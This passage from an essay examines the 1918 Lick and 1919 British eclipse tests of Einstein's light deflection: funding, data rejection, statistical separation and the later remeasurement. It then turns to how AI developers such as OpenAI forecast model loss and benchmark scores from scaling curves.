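Lick's next attempt, in 1918, had no such ties to Einstein. The observatory had its own benefactor for eclipse work, and neither of the astronomers in charge admired the theory. The eclipse of 8 June crossed the United States, and the Lick party went to Goldendale in Washington State. Its proper cameras were still on their way back from Russia, delayed in Japan because war supplies took priority. Campbell's team borrowed lenses from an observatory in Oakland and built the mountings at the site in the two weeks before the eclipse. The lenses gave sharp images over only a small area, so Curtis set the plates at a compromise focus. A gap in the clouds allowed one exposure with each of the two instruments.

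Curtis then went back to war work and did not start measuring until about May 1919. The star images were poor. He divided the stars into an inner and an outer group and compared their average displacements, rather than fitting a deflection to each star. The full deflection implied a difference of 0.15 arcseconds between the groups, and the half-deflection implied 0.08. Curtis found 0.05. Campbell relied on this comparison when he spoke against the full deflection at the Royal Astronomical Society that July.

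That short oral statement was the only account of the result that other astronomers received. Curtis moved to Pittsburgh in 1920, and Campbell had the plates measured again. Earman and Glymour, who pieced the story together from the two men's letters, print a draft report that Curtis proposed in December 1920. It gives a deflection of 0.74 arcseconds, with an error of only 0.03, from the Goldendale plates combined with some from an eclipse in 1900. The separate Goldendale values give a very different impression:

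| Plate | From east–west displacements | From north–south displacements |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.55 | 0.53 |
| B | 1.76 | 0.22 |

Both columns should give the same deflection at the limb, but the east–west values are near the full deflection and the north–south values are well below the half-deflection. Curtis gave the north–south values more weight, for reasons that Earman and Glymour could not discover. The four values average 0.86 arcseconds with his weights, almost exactly the half-deflection, and 1.02 with equal weights. A fault in the cameras is a more likely explanation than either theory. When Campbell enlarged the star images, he found them doubled and smeared, and Curtis suspected that the wooden mounting had flexed.

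Curtis was a convinced opponent of relativity, and predicted in the letter containing his draft that the theory would be discarded within ten years. But his draft was fair. In it he listed the values, pointed out how badly they disagreed and said they did not permit a decision for or against Einstein. He argued that a frank report of an indecisive result would help Lick's reputation. Campbell was more cautious and wanted further checks. In May 1921 he expected to write up the result the following week, but no report ever appeared. By July 1922 Curtis was complaining that Campbell had not even told him privately how the new measurements had come out.

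Earman and Glymour attribute the silence mainly to Campbell's horror of publishing a mistake. He had also withheld for years measurements of stellar velocities that other astronomers badly wanted. Lick Observatory's own account of its eclipse expeditions adds that Campbell telegraphed Curtis to stop publication after the British had announced their result. If so, Campbell may have been reacting to the British success as well as to the state of the plates. But the order of events in that account is unreliable, because it also describes the British reading out favourable measurements at the July 1919 meeting, when the Sobral plates were still in Brazil.

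Campbell was probably right to distrust the plates, and a printed claim that they ruled out the full deflection would have misled people. But his silence also did some damage, because Dyson and colleagues had to assess the only competing measurement from a few lines in the report of a meeting. They correctly judged that its likely error was too large to distinguish between the three alternatives, but they could not show this from the data. Lick did publish when its much better plates from 1922 agreed with Einstein. If observatories generally publish results that agree with a prediction and hold back those that don't, the published evidence will look stronger than all the measurements together would, even if each decision is defensible.

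### How the British came to do it

The idea for the 1919 expeditions came from Dyson. He chaired the Joint Permanent Eclipse Committee of the Royal Society and the Royal Astronomical Society, and he knew about general relativity mainly through Eddington. In March 1917 he pointed out in a short note, *On the opportunity afforded by the eclipse of 1919 May 29*, that the Sun would be in front of the Hyades, a cluster with an unusual number of bright stars, during the eclipse. He wrote that the eclipse should provide "ample verification, or the contrary" of Einstein's theory. He had examined photographs taken with a Greenwich telescope at the 1905 eclipse, and expected the same telescope to show about twelve of the stars.

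In November 1917 the committee decided to send two expeditions if it could. It asked the Government Grant Committee, which distributed public money for research, for £100 for instruments and £1,000 for the expeditions. Britain was still at war with Germany, where Einstein worked, and some British scientists wanted to boycott all German science. Early enquiries suggested that there might be no ships to take the astronomers. They couldn't begin to prepare in earnest until the war was ending, in November 1918, which left them less than four months. The Greenwich carpenter was still in the army, so an engineer from the Royal Naval College built the observing huts. Both of Eddington's assistants at the Cambridge observatory had died in the war, so he took a clockmaker to Principe.

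The astronomers borrowed much of the equipment. Oxford lent the main lens for Principe, and Greenwich supplied the one for Sobral. Aloysius Cortie, a Jesuit astronomer who had hoped to go to Brazil, suggested adding a smaller telescope with a 4-inch lens. They took it as a spare, and it produced the best plates of the two expeditions. No other country measured the deflection at this eclipse. Perrine and Freundlich had both wanted to, but Perrine could not get the money and Freundlich probably could not either.

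Eddington had a personal reason to go. He was a Quaker and meant to refuse military service as a conscientious objector, which would have embarrassed his university. The astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar recounted that Dyson persuaded the government to exempt Eddington on condition that he lead one of the expeditions if the war ended in time. The exemption did not depend on what deflection Eddington found, but it did leave him obliged to Dyson.

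### Six kinds of independence

A tester can be independent in some respects and not in others, so the eclipse expeditions are easier to compare if one asks separately who chose the quantity to measure, who paid, who supplied the instruments, who analysed the plates, who could publish, and what those people believed.

| | Freundlich, 1914 | Lick, 1918 | British expeditions, 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
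| Chose the quantity | Einstein | Einstein | Einstein |
| Paid | Private donors, with Einstein's help | The observatory's benefactor | Public research funds, for which the committee applied |
| Supplied instruments | Freundlich and Córdoba | Lick and an Oakland observatory | Greenwich, Oxford, Cortie and the Royal Irish Academy |
| Analysed the plates | Freundlich, had there been any | Curtis, then Campbell and his staff | Dyson's staff for Sobral, Eddington for Principe |
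| Could publish | Freundlich | Campbell | Dyson and Eddington, through the Royal Society |
| Beliefs | Favoured the theory | Curtis rejected it; Campbell preferred Newton | Eddington accepted it; Dyson was sceptical |

Einstein chose the quantity to be measured every time, which is not a weakness, because a prediction can only be tested by measuring what it is about. The choice of alternatives mattered more. In Britain, Eddington, the theory's leading supporter, defined the three outcomes the expeditions would try to distinguish. Earman and Glymour call this a false trichotomy because Newton's theory alone did not determine the deflection. With only three values to choose from, a measurement somewhat above or below 1.75 arcseconds would still count as support for Einstein's theory.

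The British did well on independence of funding and equipment, since Einstein contributed neither and the lenders had no stake in his theory. Their analysis needs a closer look because later writers accused Eddington of discarding inconvenient data. In *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), Kennefick examined the surviving worksheets for Sobral. Davidson and another Greenwich assistant, Herbert Furner, had initialled the measurements, and several key pages seem to be in Dyson's handwriting. In *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* (2009), Kennefick adds that Eddington's handwriting does not appear in the worksheets. Dyson, not Eddington, decided to set aside one telescope's plates.

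Eddington learned the 4-inch telescope's result by letter. He replied on 3 October that he was glad of the full deflection "not only because of theory", but because he could see no way to reconcile his own plates with the half-deflection. Different people in different cities did the two analyses, which for a time seemed to conflict, but the analyses were not completely separate. Eddington already knew the first, lower result from Sobral, and had gone back to his own measurements to see whether they could be made to fit it. A stricter arrangement would have kept each group from knowing the other's figures until both had finished.

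### A believer, a sceptic and an impatient theorist

Eddington made little secret of favoring Einstein's theory. Before the expeditions left, Cottingham asked Dyson what would happen if they found twice Einstein's deflection, and Dyson answered that Eddington would go mad and Cottingham would have to come home alone. Eddington was also a pacifist who wanted British and German scientists to work together again, and a British confirmation of a theory from Berlin would help. But he was less certain of the theory than Dyson's joke suggests. In December 1918 he told the mathematician Hermann Weyl that the failure to find the predicted reddening of sunlight was "rather a severe blow" to those who liked relativity. A few months later he wrote that the expeditions might find no deflection at all, and that this result would have the most far-reaching consequences.

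Dyson told an American colleague in March 1920 that the result had been "contrary to my expectations". He wrote this four months after announcing a sensational finding, which gave him an obvious reason to say that it had surprised him. But other evidence supports him. Eddington told Weyl that Dyson had been very sceptical while the expeditions were being prepared, and Earman and Glymour, who are much harder on Eddington, also accept that Dyson thought the theory too good to be true.

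Dyson's doubts made him a useful check on Eddington, but the two men were friends and had worked closely together for years. Unlike Curtis at Lick, nobody on either expedition wanted the theory to fail. An opponent like him might have questioned the three alternatives or asked to measure the plates himself. But Curtis also made so many mistakes in his calculations that Campbell eventually stopped trusting them, which shows the risk of relying on opponents alone.

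Einstein found it hard even to get news of the measurement. Direct communication between England and Germany was still practically impossible, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Telegram from Hendrik A. Lorentz to Albert Einstein* (2010). On 12 September, Einstein wrote to his friend Paul Ehrenfest in the Netherlands to ask if anyone there had news. The same day, at a meeting in Bournemouth, Eddington said only that his plates showed a deflection between the two predicted values, and that he hoped the larger would prove correct. Lorentz telegraphed this provisional result to Einstein on 22 September, the date given in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein's *Calendar 1919*.

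Before the final figure was ready, Einstein reported in a note for *Die Naturwissenschaften*, dated 9 October, that the British had found the deflection general relativity predicted, and he quoted the provisional range. Rüdiger calls this a big gamble, since Einstein had only hearsay to go on. Einstein could not influence the measurement, but he could tell German readers what it meant before the astronomers presented their results four weeks later.

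Einstein had no power to stop an unfavourable result from appearing. Campbell, at Lick, could withhold his own observatory's result, and he did so without any pressure from Einstein. An outside evaluator with no obligations to an AI developer might likewise withhold a measurement that was messy or likely to embarrass the evaluator. A commitment to publish would therefore have to bind the evaluator as well as the developer, and cover indecisive results like the one in Curtis's draft.

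## How the photographs became a number, and why one telescope's result was set aside

The astronomers had to measure the deflection from shifts of a few hundredths of a millimetre on glass plates. The 4-inch telescope at Sobral had a focal length of 19 feet, so one arcsecond on the sky covered 0.028 millimetres of plate. On the shorter astrographic telescopes it covered only 0.017 millimetres. Dyson told the Royal Astronomical Society in December 1919 that astronomers could easily measure such lengths on good photographs. He later pointed out, according to Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, that the shifts were ten times as large as those used to find the distances of stars. It was harder to separate the Sun's effect from several ordinary causes that also move a star's image.

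### Seven stars and six plate constants

Each telescope lay flat in a hut while a coelostat, a mirror driven by clockwork, reflected the moving sky into it. Crommelin and Davidson took eight photographs with the 4-inch telescope during totality, exposing each for 28 seconds. Cloud spoiled one, and the other seven each showed the same seven stars. In July they photographed these stars again before dawn, with the same telescope in the same place.

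At Greenwich, Davidson and Furner compared the eclipse plates with the July plates by measuring both against an extra photograph of the same stars. The observers had taken this photograph through the back of the glass so that it came out as a mirror image. Davidson and Furner laid it face to face on each of the other plates, so that each star appeared as two dots no more than a third of a millimetre apart, and measured the gap. Subtracting the July gaps from the eclipse gaps removed the extra plate from the calculation. Both men measured every plate, turned it through 180 degrees and measured it again, and their readings did not differ noticeably.

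Dyson and colleagues described each star's east–west gap, Dx, and north–south gap, Dy, with two equations, in which x and y give the star's position on the plate:

Dx = ax + by + c + αEx

Dy = dx + ey + f + αEy

The letters a to f are the six plate constants, which describe how two photographs of the same stars can differ even if nothing has happened to the starlight. The constants c and f represent the shift, equal for every star, that occurs when one plate lies slightly to the side of the other. The constants b and d represent a slight rotation between the plates, and a and e represent a difference in scale. The last term is the Sun's effect. Ex and Ey are the two parts of a shift that points away from the Sun and shrinks with distance from it, and α is the size of that shift at 50 arcminutes from the Sun's centre.

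Seven stars give seven equations in each direction, but each set has only four unknowns: three plate constants and α. The spare equations let the astronomers see how well the stars agreed with one another. The average α came to 0.625 arcseconds. The Sun's radius that day was 15.8 arcminutes, and the deflection is inversely proportional to distance, so the deflection at the limb was

0.625 × 50 / 15.8 = 1.98 arcseconds

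The north–south measurements alone gave 1.94 and the east–west ones 2.06. The astronomers gave the north–south figure twice the weight because the stars happened to lie where more of the expected shift was north–south.

### A stretched photograph and bent light

Errors in the scale constants were the most dangerous, because slight magnification of the eclipse plate moves every star outwards, just as the Sun's bending of light does. Kennefick explains that the two can be told apart because magnification has the largest effect on stars far from the centre, while the Sun's gravity has the largest effect on the stars closest to it.

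For example, the full deflection would move a star at 2 solar radii from the Sun's centre by 0.88 arcseconds and a star at 5.5 radii by 0.32. These distances roughly span the range on the Sobral plates. If the true deflection were only half as large, the stars would move by 0.44 and 0.16 arcseconds. A change of scale could add the missing 0.44 arcseconds to the inner star's shift, but it would also add 1.21 to the outer star's, making it 1.37 arcseconds instead of 0.32. With sharp images, this would be easy to tell apart from the full deflection.

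The table shows the outward shifts, in arcseconds, that remained on the 4-inch plates after the astronomers had removed the plate constants.

| Star | Distance from the Sun's centre, in solar radii | Half-deflection | Full deflection | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa-2 Tauri | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Piazzi IV 82 | 2.1 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Kappa-1 Tauri | 2.3 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
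| Piazzi IV 61 | 3.3 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Upsilon Tauri | 4.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 72 Tauri | 5.3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 66 Tauri | 5.5 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

For six of the seven stars, the measured shift is closer to the full deflection. The exception, 66 Tauri, is the farthest from the Sun, where the two predictions differ by only 0.16 arcseconds.

The distinction is much harder to draw when the images are blurred or there are few stars. Eddington calculated how much an observer loses by working out the scale from the same stars as the deflection. According to Einstein's theory, the largest relative shift on the plates should be 1.2 arcseconds if the scale is already known, but the usable shift falls to 0.67 if it isn't. To tell the full deflection from the half, he therefore had to detect a difference of about 0.6 arcseconds with a known scale, or about 0.3 without one.

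### Why Eddington also photographed Arcturus

The eclipse took place in the afternoon on Principe, so Eddington would have had to wait months to photograph the same stars at the same position in a dark sky. He relied instead on comparison plates that a colleague had taken at Oxford in January and February, before the lens was removed from its usual telescope. But the scale of the photographs might have differed slightly on Principe, where the lens was in a new tube, behind a mirror, and in a tropical climate. To check for this, Eddington used plates of a different group of stars, around Arcturus, taken both at Oxford and on Principe.

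The Sun was nowhere near Arcturus, so any shift between the two sets of check plates had to come from the equipment or the air. Eddington found no shifts comparable to those on the eclipse plates. A bright star near the middle of the check field gave the best comparison, because it was in about the same position as the two stars that the Sun should have displaced most. It was out of place by 0.13 arcseconds north–south, while those two had moved by about 1 arcsecond.

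Because of cloud, only two of Eddington's 16 eclipse plates were worth using, and each showed five stars, too few to find the scale and the deflection together. He therefore used the check plates for a second purpose, to find the scale. They showed that photographs from Principe were about 0.037 per cent larger than those from Oxford, and he assumed that the same held during the eclipse. When planning the expedition he had thought this method too risky, and he admitted in the report that he had changed his mind. He argued that the temperature on the island had varied by no more than about 4 degrees Fahrenheit throughout the visit, and that the cloud had shielded the mirror from the Sun's heat.

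Eddington compared each of the two plates with two Oxford plates and got 1.94, 1.44, 1.55 and 1.67 arcseconds. A small correction brought the average down from 1.65 to 1.61. He had to assume some deflection to work out how the plates were rotated, and he chose three-quarters of Einstein's predicted value, midway between the two rival predictions. He also ignored a third plate that gave 2.9 arcseconds, because its uncertainty made it practically worthless.

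But Eddington's result depended heavily on the scale. According to Dyson and colleagues, an error of one part in ten thousand in the scale would have changed the answer by 0.68 arcseconds. Eddington averaged five measurements of the scale. If he had used the largest instead, the deflection would have dropped by 0.52 to about 1.1 arcseconds, closer to the half-deflection than to the full one.

### How much each telescope could decide

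The astronomers stated their uncertainties as probable errors. If errors follow the usual bell curve, half are smaller than the probable error and half are larger. Multiplying a probable error by 1.48 gives the standard deviation, which scientists use today. The 4-inch telescope's 0.12 becomes 0.18, and Principe's 0.30 becomes 0.45. Modern accounts sometimes mix the two measures. The table in Crispino and Kennefick, for instance, gives the standard deviation for the 4-inch telescope but the probable error for Principe, which makes Principe look more precise than it was.

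A useful way to judge an instrument is by its separation, the gap between the rival predictions divided by the standard deviation of the measurement:

separation = (1.75 − 0.87) / standard deviation

| Telescope | Deflection at the limb, in arcseconds | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 4.9 |
| Principe astrographic | 1.61 ± 0.45 | 2.0 |
| Sobral astrographic | 0.93, or 1.52 if its scale had not changed | No error stated in the 1920 report |

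An astronomer who can estimate the error before taking the measurement can also calculate the separation, because it does not depend on the result. Suppose that one of the two predictions is right and the astronomer chooses whichever is nearer to the measurement. Random error then leads to the wrong choice less than once in a hundred attempts if the separation is 4.9, and about once in six if it is 2.0.

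The 4-inch result is 1.3 standard deviations above the full deflection and 6.2 above the half-deflection. The Principe result is 0.3 below the full deflection and 1.6 above the half-deflection. Eddington wrote that his Principe plates made the half-deflection "at least very improbable", which was too strong. If the errors followed the bell curve, the Principe result of 1.61 was less than four times as likely under the full deflection as under the half. The Principe plates gave Einstein modest support, and the case against the half-deflection rested on seven photographs from the 4-inch telescope, which the expedition had taken as a spare.

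### Zero, half or full

Zero was the easiest of the three values the expeditions set out to compare to rule out from the photographs, since even the Principe result is 3.6 standard deviations away from it.

Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody defend the three-way choice, which Earman and Glymour had called false. They argue that no other value had strong theoretical support at the time, and that scientists still test new, imprecise measurements by asking which available theory they fit. They give the first image of a black hole as a recent example.

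The defence is sound as a reason to prefer one of the three theories, but weaker as evidence that Einstein's value is correct. In terms of γ, the number that measures how much a given mass curves space, zero deflection corresponds to −1, the half-deflection to 0 and the full deflection to 1. The 4-inch result gives γ = 1.26 ± 0.21, so it ruled out flat space but could not have distinguished Einstein's theory from one that predicted a deflection of 1.9 or 2.0 arcseconds. Nobody had proposed such a theory, so limiting the choice to three theories did no harm in 1919. Doing the same would be less safe for a quantity with no settled theory behind it, because the true value might be one that nobody has proposed.

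### The telescope that lost its focus

The Greenwich astronomers had planned to use the astrographic telescope as their main instrument at Sobral because its wide field took in up to twelve stars. Trial photographs showed that its mirror distorted the images, so the observers covered the outer part of the lens and decided to stay until July to take comparison plates. The mirror's clockwork also made the images swing back and forth about every 30 seconds. But the focus was good on the night of 27 May, two days before the eclipse.

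At three in the morning on 30 May, the observers developed four of the plates and found that the focus had changed badly. A note made at the time ends: "It seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates." The focusing scale had not moved, and by July the telescope was back in focus without any adjustment. The observers blamed the Sun's heat, which had probably warped the mirror. Dyson reported the problem to the Royal Astronomical Society on 13 June, and the Greenwich worksheets begin on 2 September. The observers therefore distrusted the telescope about three months before anyone at Greenwich could have known which prediction its plates would support.

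Davidson and Furner still measured these plates first, and only in declination, the north–south coordinate. *Not Only Because of Theory* swaps the coordinates in one passage, but Dyson and colleagues say they measured only declinations because the east–west positions had little weight. The shift due to the Sun was larger in declination, but leaving out the east–west positions was a serious disadvantage because they held much of the information about the scale.

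The sixteen usable plates gave deflections from 0.00 to 1.91 arcseconds, with an average of 0.86. A second calculation, from the five brightest stars, gave 0.93. In that calculation the deflection and the scale were closely linked. If s is the difference in scale between the eclipse plates and the July plates, in parts per ten thousand, the published equation is approximately

deflection at the limb = 1.7 − 0.23 × s

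Estimating s from the star positions gave about 3.4, and so a deflection of 0.93 arcseconds. But the known effects of the atmosphere and the Earth's motion contributed only 0.8 to s. If the telescope's own scale had not changed, s was 0.8 and the deflection was 1.52 arcseconds. The difference between the two results corresponds to a change of less than a millimetre in the effective length of a telescope of nearly three and a half metres.

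The instrument also seems to have changed during the eclipse. On the last four plates, the combined shift due to deflection and scale was only about half as large as on the earlier ones, and neither the Sun's gravity nor the distance of the stars could have changed in those few minutes.

Kennefick suggests that Dyson probably reasoned as follows. If the figure of 0.93 was right, the telescope's magnification had changed, which meant it had malfunctioned. If the telescope had only gone out of focus, its result agreed with those of the other two. Either way, it was poor evidence for the half-deflection. It was also poor evidence for the full deflection, because nobody could show that the scale had stayed the same. Dyson published both figures and gave little weight to either.

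Dyson's first draft, which was less cautious, averaged the results from the two Sobral telescopes to get 1.83 arcseconds, which he noted was very close to Einstein's value. Eddington objected on 21 October, in a letter printed in *Not Only Because of Theory*. He particularly disliked the average "because it makes the mean come so near the truth", and thought it arbitrary to try to improve a good result by mixing in one that clearly disagreed with it. The letter shows that Eddington already regarded Einstein's value as the truth, but he was arguing against a figure that would have looked better for Einstein, since 1.83 is closer to 1.75 than 1.98 is.

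### The missing rule

The astronomers had not set rules beforehand for excluding data, such as how sharp an image had to be, how many stars a plate had to show, or what to do if two telescopes disagreed. Dyson chose the figure from the 4-inch plates as the Sobral expedition's result after seeing the figures from both telescopes. Eddington chose his two plates and his method for determining the scale after seeing how little usable data the cloud had left him.

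A rule set in advance needs to describe the faults that disqualify data, because nobody can know beforehand which instrument will have them. If the planners had promised in 1918 to rely on their main instrument, they would have chosen the astrographic telescope and committed themselves to its faulty plates. A promise to exclude any telescope whose focus changed between the trial photographs and the eclipse would have removed those plates on 30 May, before anyone had measured a star on them.

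Dyson and colleagues also published more complete data for one Sobral telescope than for the other. They printed every star position from the 4-inch plates, and the American astronomer Henry Norris Russell soon repeated the calculation and confirmed both the result and its stated error. For the astrographic plates, they printed the result from each plate but the underlying measurements for only the five brightest stars. Readers could therefore recalculate all of the accepted result but only part of the rejected one, which needed checking more.

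### The charge of bias

Earman and Glymour argued that the expeditions confirmed Einstein's theory only because Dyson and Eddington threw out a good part of the data and ignored the disagreements in what remained. They accused Eddington in particular of preferring his own inferior plates from Principe and suppressing the unfavourable ones from Sobral. Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch repeated the criticism in their popular 1993 book *The Golem*. In online reviews of later books, the criticism became a story of faked results.

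Part of the charge is wrong, because it was the sceptical Dyson, rather than Eddington, who rejected the astrographic plates. The astronomers also did not hide the rejected result. It has its own section in the report, and Crommelin gave both 0.93 and 1.52 in a short article in *Nature*.

Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody dispute the statistics that led Earman and Glymour to conclude that the two telescopes deserved about equal weight. Earman and Glymour had given the rejected result a standard deviation of 0.48 arcseconds, about the same as Principe's 0.45. These figures are not comparable, because 0.48 measures how much the individual Sobral plates differed from one another, whereas 0.45 is the uncertainty of Principe's final average and includes an allowance for error in the scale. When Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody used the same measure for both, the Principe results differed from one another by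 only 0.22 arcseconds.

Averaging reduces independent errors but not errors that all the measurements share. If the errors on the 18 measurements are independent, their average is about 4 times (the square root of 18) more accurate than a single measurement. The rejected result would then be accurate to about 0.11 arcseconds and would be strong evidence for the half-deflection. But if the mirror altered the scale of every plate, all 18 measurements are wrong in the same direction, and averaging them does not help. Whether the rejected plates look decisive or worthless therefore depends almost entirely on the error assigned to their result. The physicist Francis Everitt, who also criticised the rejection in 1980, gave an error of only 0.05 arcseconds without explaining where he got it. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody got 0.90 from their own fit.

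They also calculated what the result would have been if Dyson had kept the rejected plates. The two accepted telescopes together give 1.93 ± 0.17 arcseconds. Adding the rejected plates with an error of 0.90 gives 1.90 ± 0.16, and adding them with Earman and Glymour's error of 0.48 gives 1.82 ± 0.16. Including the rejected plates brings the result closer to Einstein's value, and each of these averages is about six standard deviations from the half-deflection.

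This is a strong reply, but it depends on trusting the small error stated for the 4-inch telescope, which dominates every average. A critic who distrusted all the stated errors and counted the three telescopes equally would get 1.51 arcseconds, which is between the two predictions, as Earman and Glymour supposed, but much closer to the full deflection.

The philosopher Samuel Schindler wrote in 2013 that Kennefick's defence was ineffective against Earman and Glymour, and cited Everitt as independent support for them. Everitt's unexplained error of 0.05 is weak support. But showing that Dyson made the decision does not by itself show that the decision was right. A critic can accept all of Kennefick's history and still ask why the Principe plates were kept when the Sobral ones were set aside.

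William Campbell of Lick had raised the same question in 1923. Eddington gave considerable weight to a few poor images from Africa, while better images from a similar telescope in Brazil were given almost no weight, and Campbell wrote that "the logic of the situation does not seem entirely clear". Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody suggest that Campbell may only have been stressing the need for a second experiment, but the sentence reads more naturally as a criticism.

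Eddington had anticipated this objection in the report. He conceded that the Sobral telescope showed more stars and probably had better images. His own plates had real advantages in the independent scale, which roughly doubled the shift he could look for, and a steady temperature. But he was defending his own work, and *Not Only Because of Theory* accepts that his enthusiasm may have made him keep data that another astronomer would have discarded. The charge of bias is most plausible for the Principe plates, but it matters least there because they added so little to the result.

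### The plates measured again

In 1978, ahead of the centenary of Einstein's birth, the Royal Greenwich Observatory took the Sobral plates out of storage. The Principe plates appear to be lost. A member of staff measured the star positions with a modern machine, this time in both coordinates on the astrographic plates too, and Geoffrey Harvey analysed them by computer. He published the results in 1979:

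| Telescope | 1919, in arcseconds | 1979, in arcseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Sobral astrographic | 0.93 or 1.52 | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

The new value for the rejected telescope is almost the same as the one Dyson had obtained by assuming that its scale had not changed. The result no longer favours the half-deflection, but it is still weak, as Harvey acknowledged, because it is only two standard deviations from that value. Harvey's combined figure for both telescopes was 1.87 ± 0.13.

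Andrew Murray, who wrote the software, told Kennefick that the main problem in 1919 was the method of calculation rather than the poor images. He thought the method relied too heavily on an uncertain value for the scale. If he is right, Dyson was correct to distrust the figure of 0.93, but the plates held more information than his team extracted. The team could have measured the east–west positions in 1919, although solving for everything at once would have taken a lot of calculation by hand.

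The remeasurement checks the reading of the plates and the arithmetic, but it cannot reveal a fault that affected the 4-inch telescope during the eclipse, because any such fault is recorded in the plates. Only observations at other eclipses, with other instruments, could test for that. Harvey's team also knew the accepted value of the deflection before they began.

### Other eclipses, and no eclipse at all

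Dyson and his colleagues planned to repeat the measurement at the eclipse of September 1922, using check plates to fix the scale independently, as Eddington had done. Bad weather prevented this, but the Lick party in Australia succeeded, and Campbell and Robert Trumpler reported 1.72 ± 0.11 arcseconds, a separation of 8. Two other teams at the same eclipse obtained values between 1.2 and 2.3. According to Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, it was only after the Lick result that Dyson fully accepted that no hidden error had spoiled the 1919 measurements.

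Later eclipses added little precision. Will describes the last major attempt, in Mauritania in 1973, when American astronomers had a temperature-controlled hut, better photographic plates and a computer. Because of dust, they got only about 150 star images instead of the thousand or more they had hoped for. They measured 0.95 ± 0.11 times the predicted deflection, a separation of about 4.5, slightly worse than that of the 4-inch telescope at Sobral. The physicist Dennis Sciama had suggested in 1969 that the published eclipse results might have varied more if the observers had not known what value they were supposed to find.

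Radio astronomers removed that doubt by measuring so precisely that small adjustments towards an expected answer could not affect the choice between the two values. They measure the positions of quasars, distant sources of radio waves, as the Sun passes near them in the sky. The Sun is comparatively faint at radio wavelengths, so they do not need an eclipse and can repeat the observation for years. Analyses of data up to 2010 put γ within about one part in ten thousand of Einstein's value. In those measurements, the half deflection and the full deflection are more than 8,000 standard errors apart.

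## What AI developers predict in numbers, and how

Einstein derived his prediction that the Sun would bend starlight by 1.75 arcseconds from equations that left him nothing to adjust. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so developers predict how large models will perform by extrapolating from small ones. They also publish rules for dividing computing power between bigger models and more text, and forecast when models will gain abilities that none has yet. Outsiders can check these extrapolations and rules if they have the data, but developers often word the dated forecasts so loosely that it is hard to say what would count against them.

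### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss

A training run on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is too expensive to repeat with different settings. The engineers therefore needed methods that behaved in the same way at every size. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains, they trained smaller models by the same methods, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted a curve to the losses:

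L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used for training and L is the final loss. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the part of the loss that more computing power cannot remove, because even a perfect model could not always guess the next word.

Suppose three small runs end with losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28, each using ten times the computing power of the one before. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 0.8 times as much. If each further increase lowers the loss by 0.8 times as much as the last, the next four will lower it by about 0.26, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13. A run with ten thousand times the computing power of the third should therefore end at about 1.52. With further increases, the loss would approach 1.00, which is c. If C is 1 for the smallest run, a is 2 and b is about −0.097.

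Such a long extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the third run had ended at 2.27 instead of 2.28, the same procedure would have predicted 1.43 for the large run instead of 1.52, and put the floor at 0.71. If there were no floor, the loss would be expected to keep falling by about 12 per cent at each step, which fits the three small runs almost as well and predicts 1.35. The gap between 1.52 and 1.35 is only about twice the change produced by an error of 0.01 in one small run. In 1919 almost all the uncertainty was in the measurement, since Einstein's formula gave a definite number. A forecast from a fitted curve is itself uncertain, and developers need to state that uncertainty as well.

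OpenAI forecast the final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and tested the forecast on some of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. It reported that the curve predicted the loss with high accuracy. But it did not give a margin of error or a rival value that the result ruled out, and it published the forecast only together with the outcome.

OpenAI also withheld the amount of computing power, citing competition and safety. Its graph sets GPT-4's computing power at 1 and shows each smaller model's as a fraction of that. Changing the unit of C changes a but not b or c, so a reader could measure the points on the graph and check whether the curve passes through them. The reader would still have to trust that the fractions are correct, and could not use the curve to predict results for another company's model.

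### From loss to test scores

OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to what users care about, GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that produce a working program. For groups of problems, the engineers found that this relationship held approximately:

average of −ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The constants α and k are positive. Suppose a small model's typical pass rate is 5 per cent, which makes the left-hand side 3.0, and each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the left-hand side by 0.75. After a thousandfold increase, the left-hand side is 1.27 and the typical pass rate is 28 per cent.

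OpenAI registered these forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using only information it had before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a graph for one group, where the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were, by its account, almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Reporting this miss gives some reassurance that OpenAI did not simply select its successes. But the forecasts did not cover the hardest problems. The method requires an estimate of how often smaller models solve a problem, which is impossible to get if they never solve it. A larger model is most likely to show a new ability on such problems.

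OpenAI conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict. In a task called hindsight neglect, for example, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The company also reported GPT-4's results in more than thirty exams, including a simulated bar exam on which it scored around the top tenth of candidates, but published no advance forecasts for them. It planned to register predictions for a wider range of abilities before training future large models, but did not mention making the register public.

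Other researchers have since measured how well such extrapolations work. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen extrapolated scores to models with ten times the computing power. His average error was 6 percentage points for a large collection of tasks taken together and 18 points for individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed published results and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39 per cent of cases.

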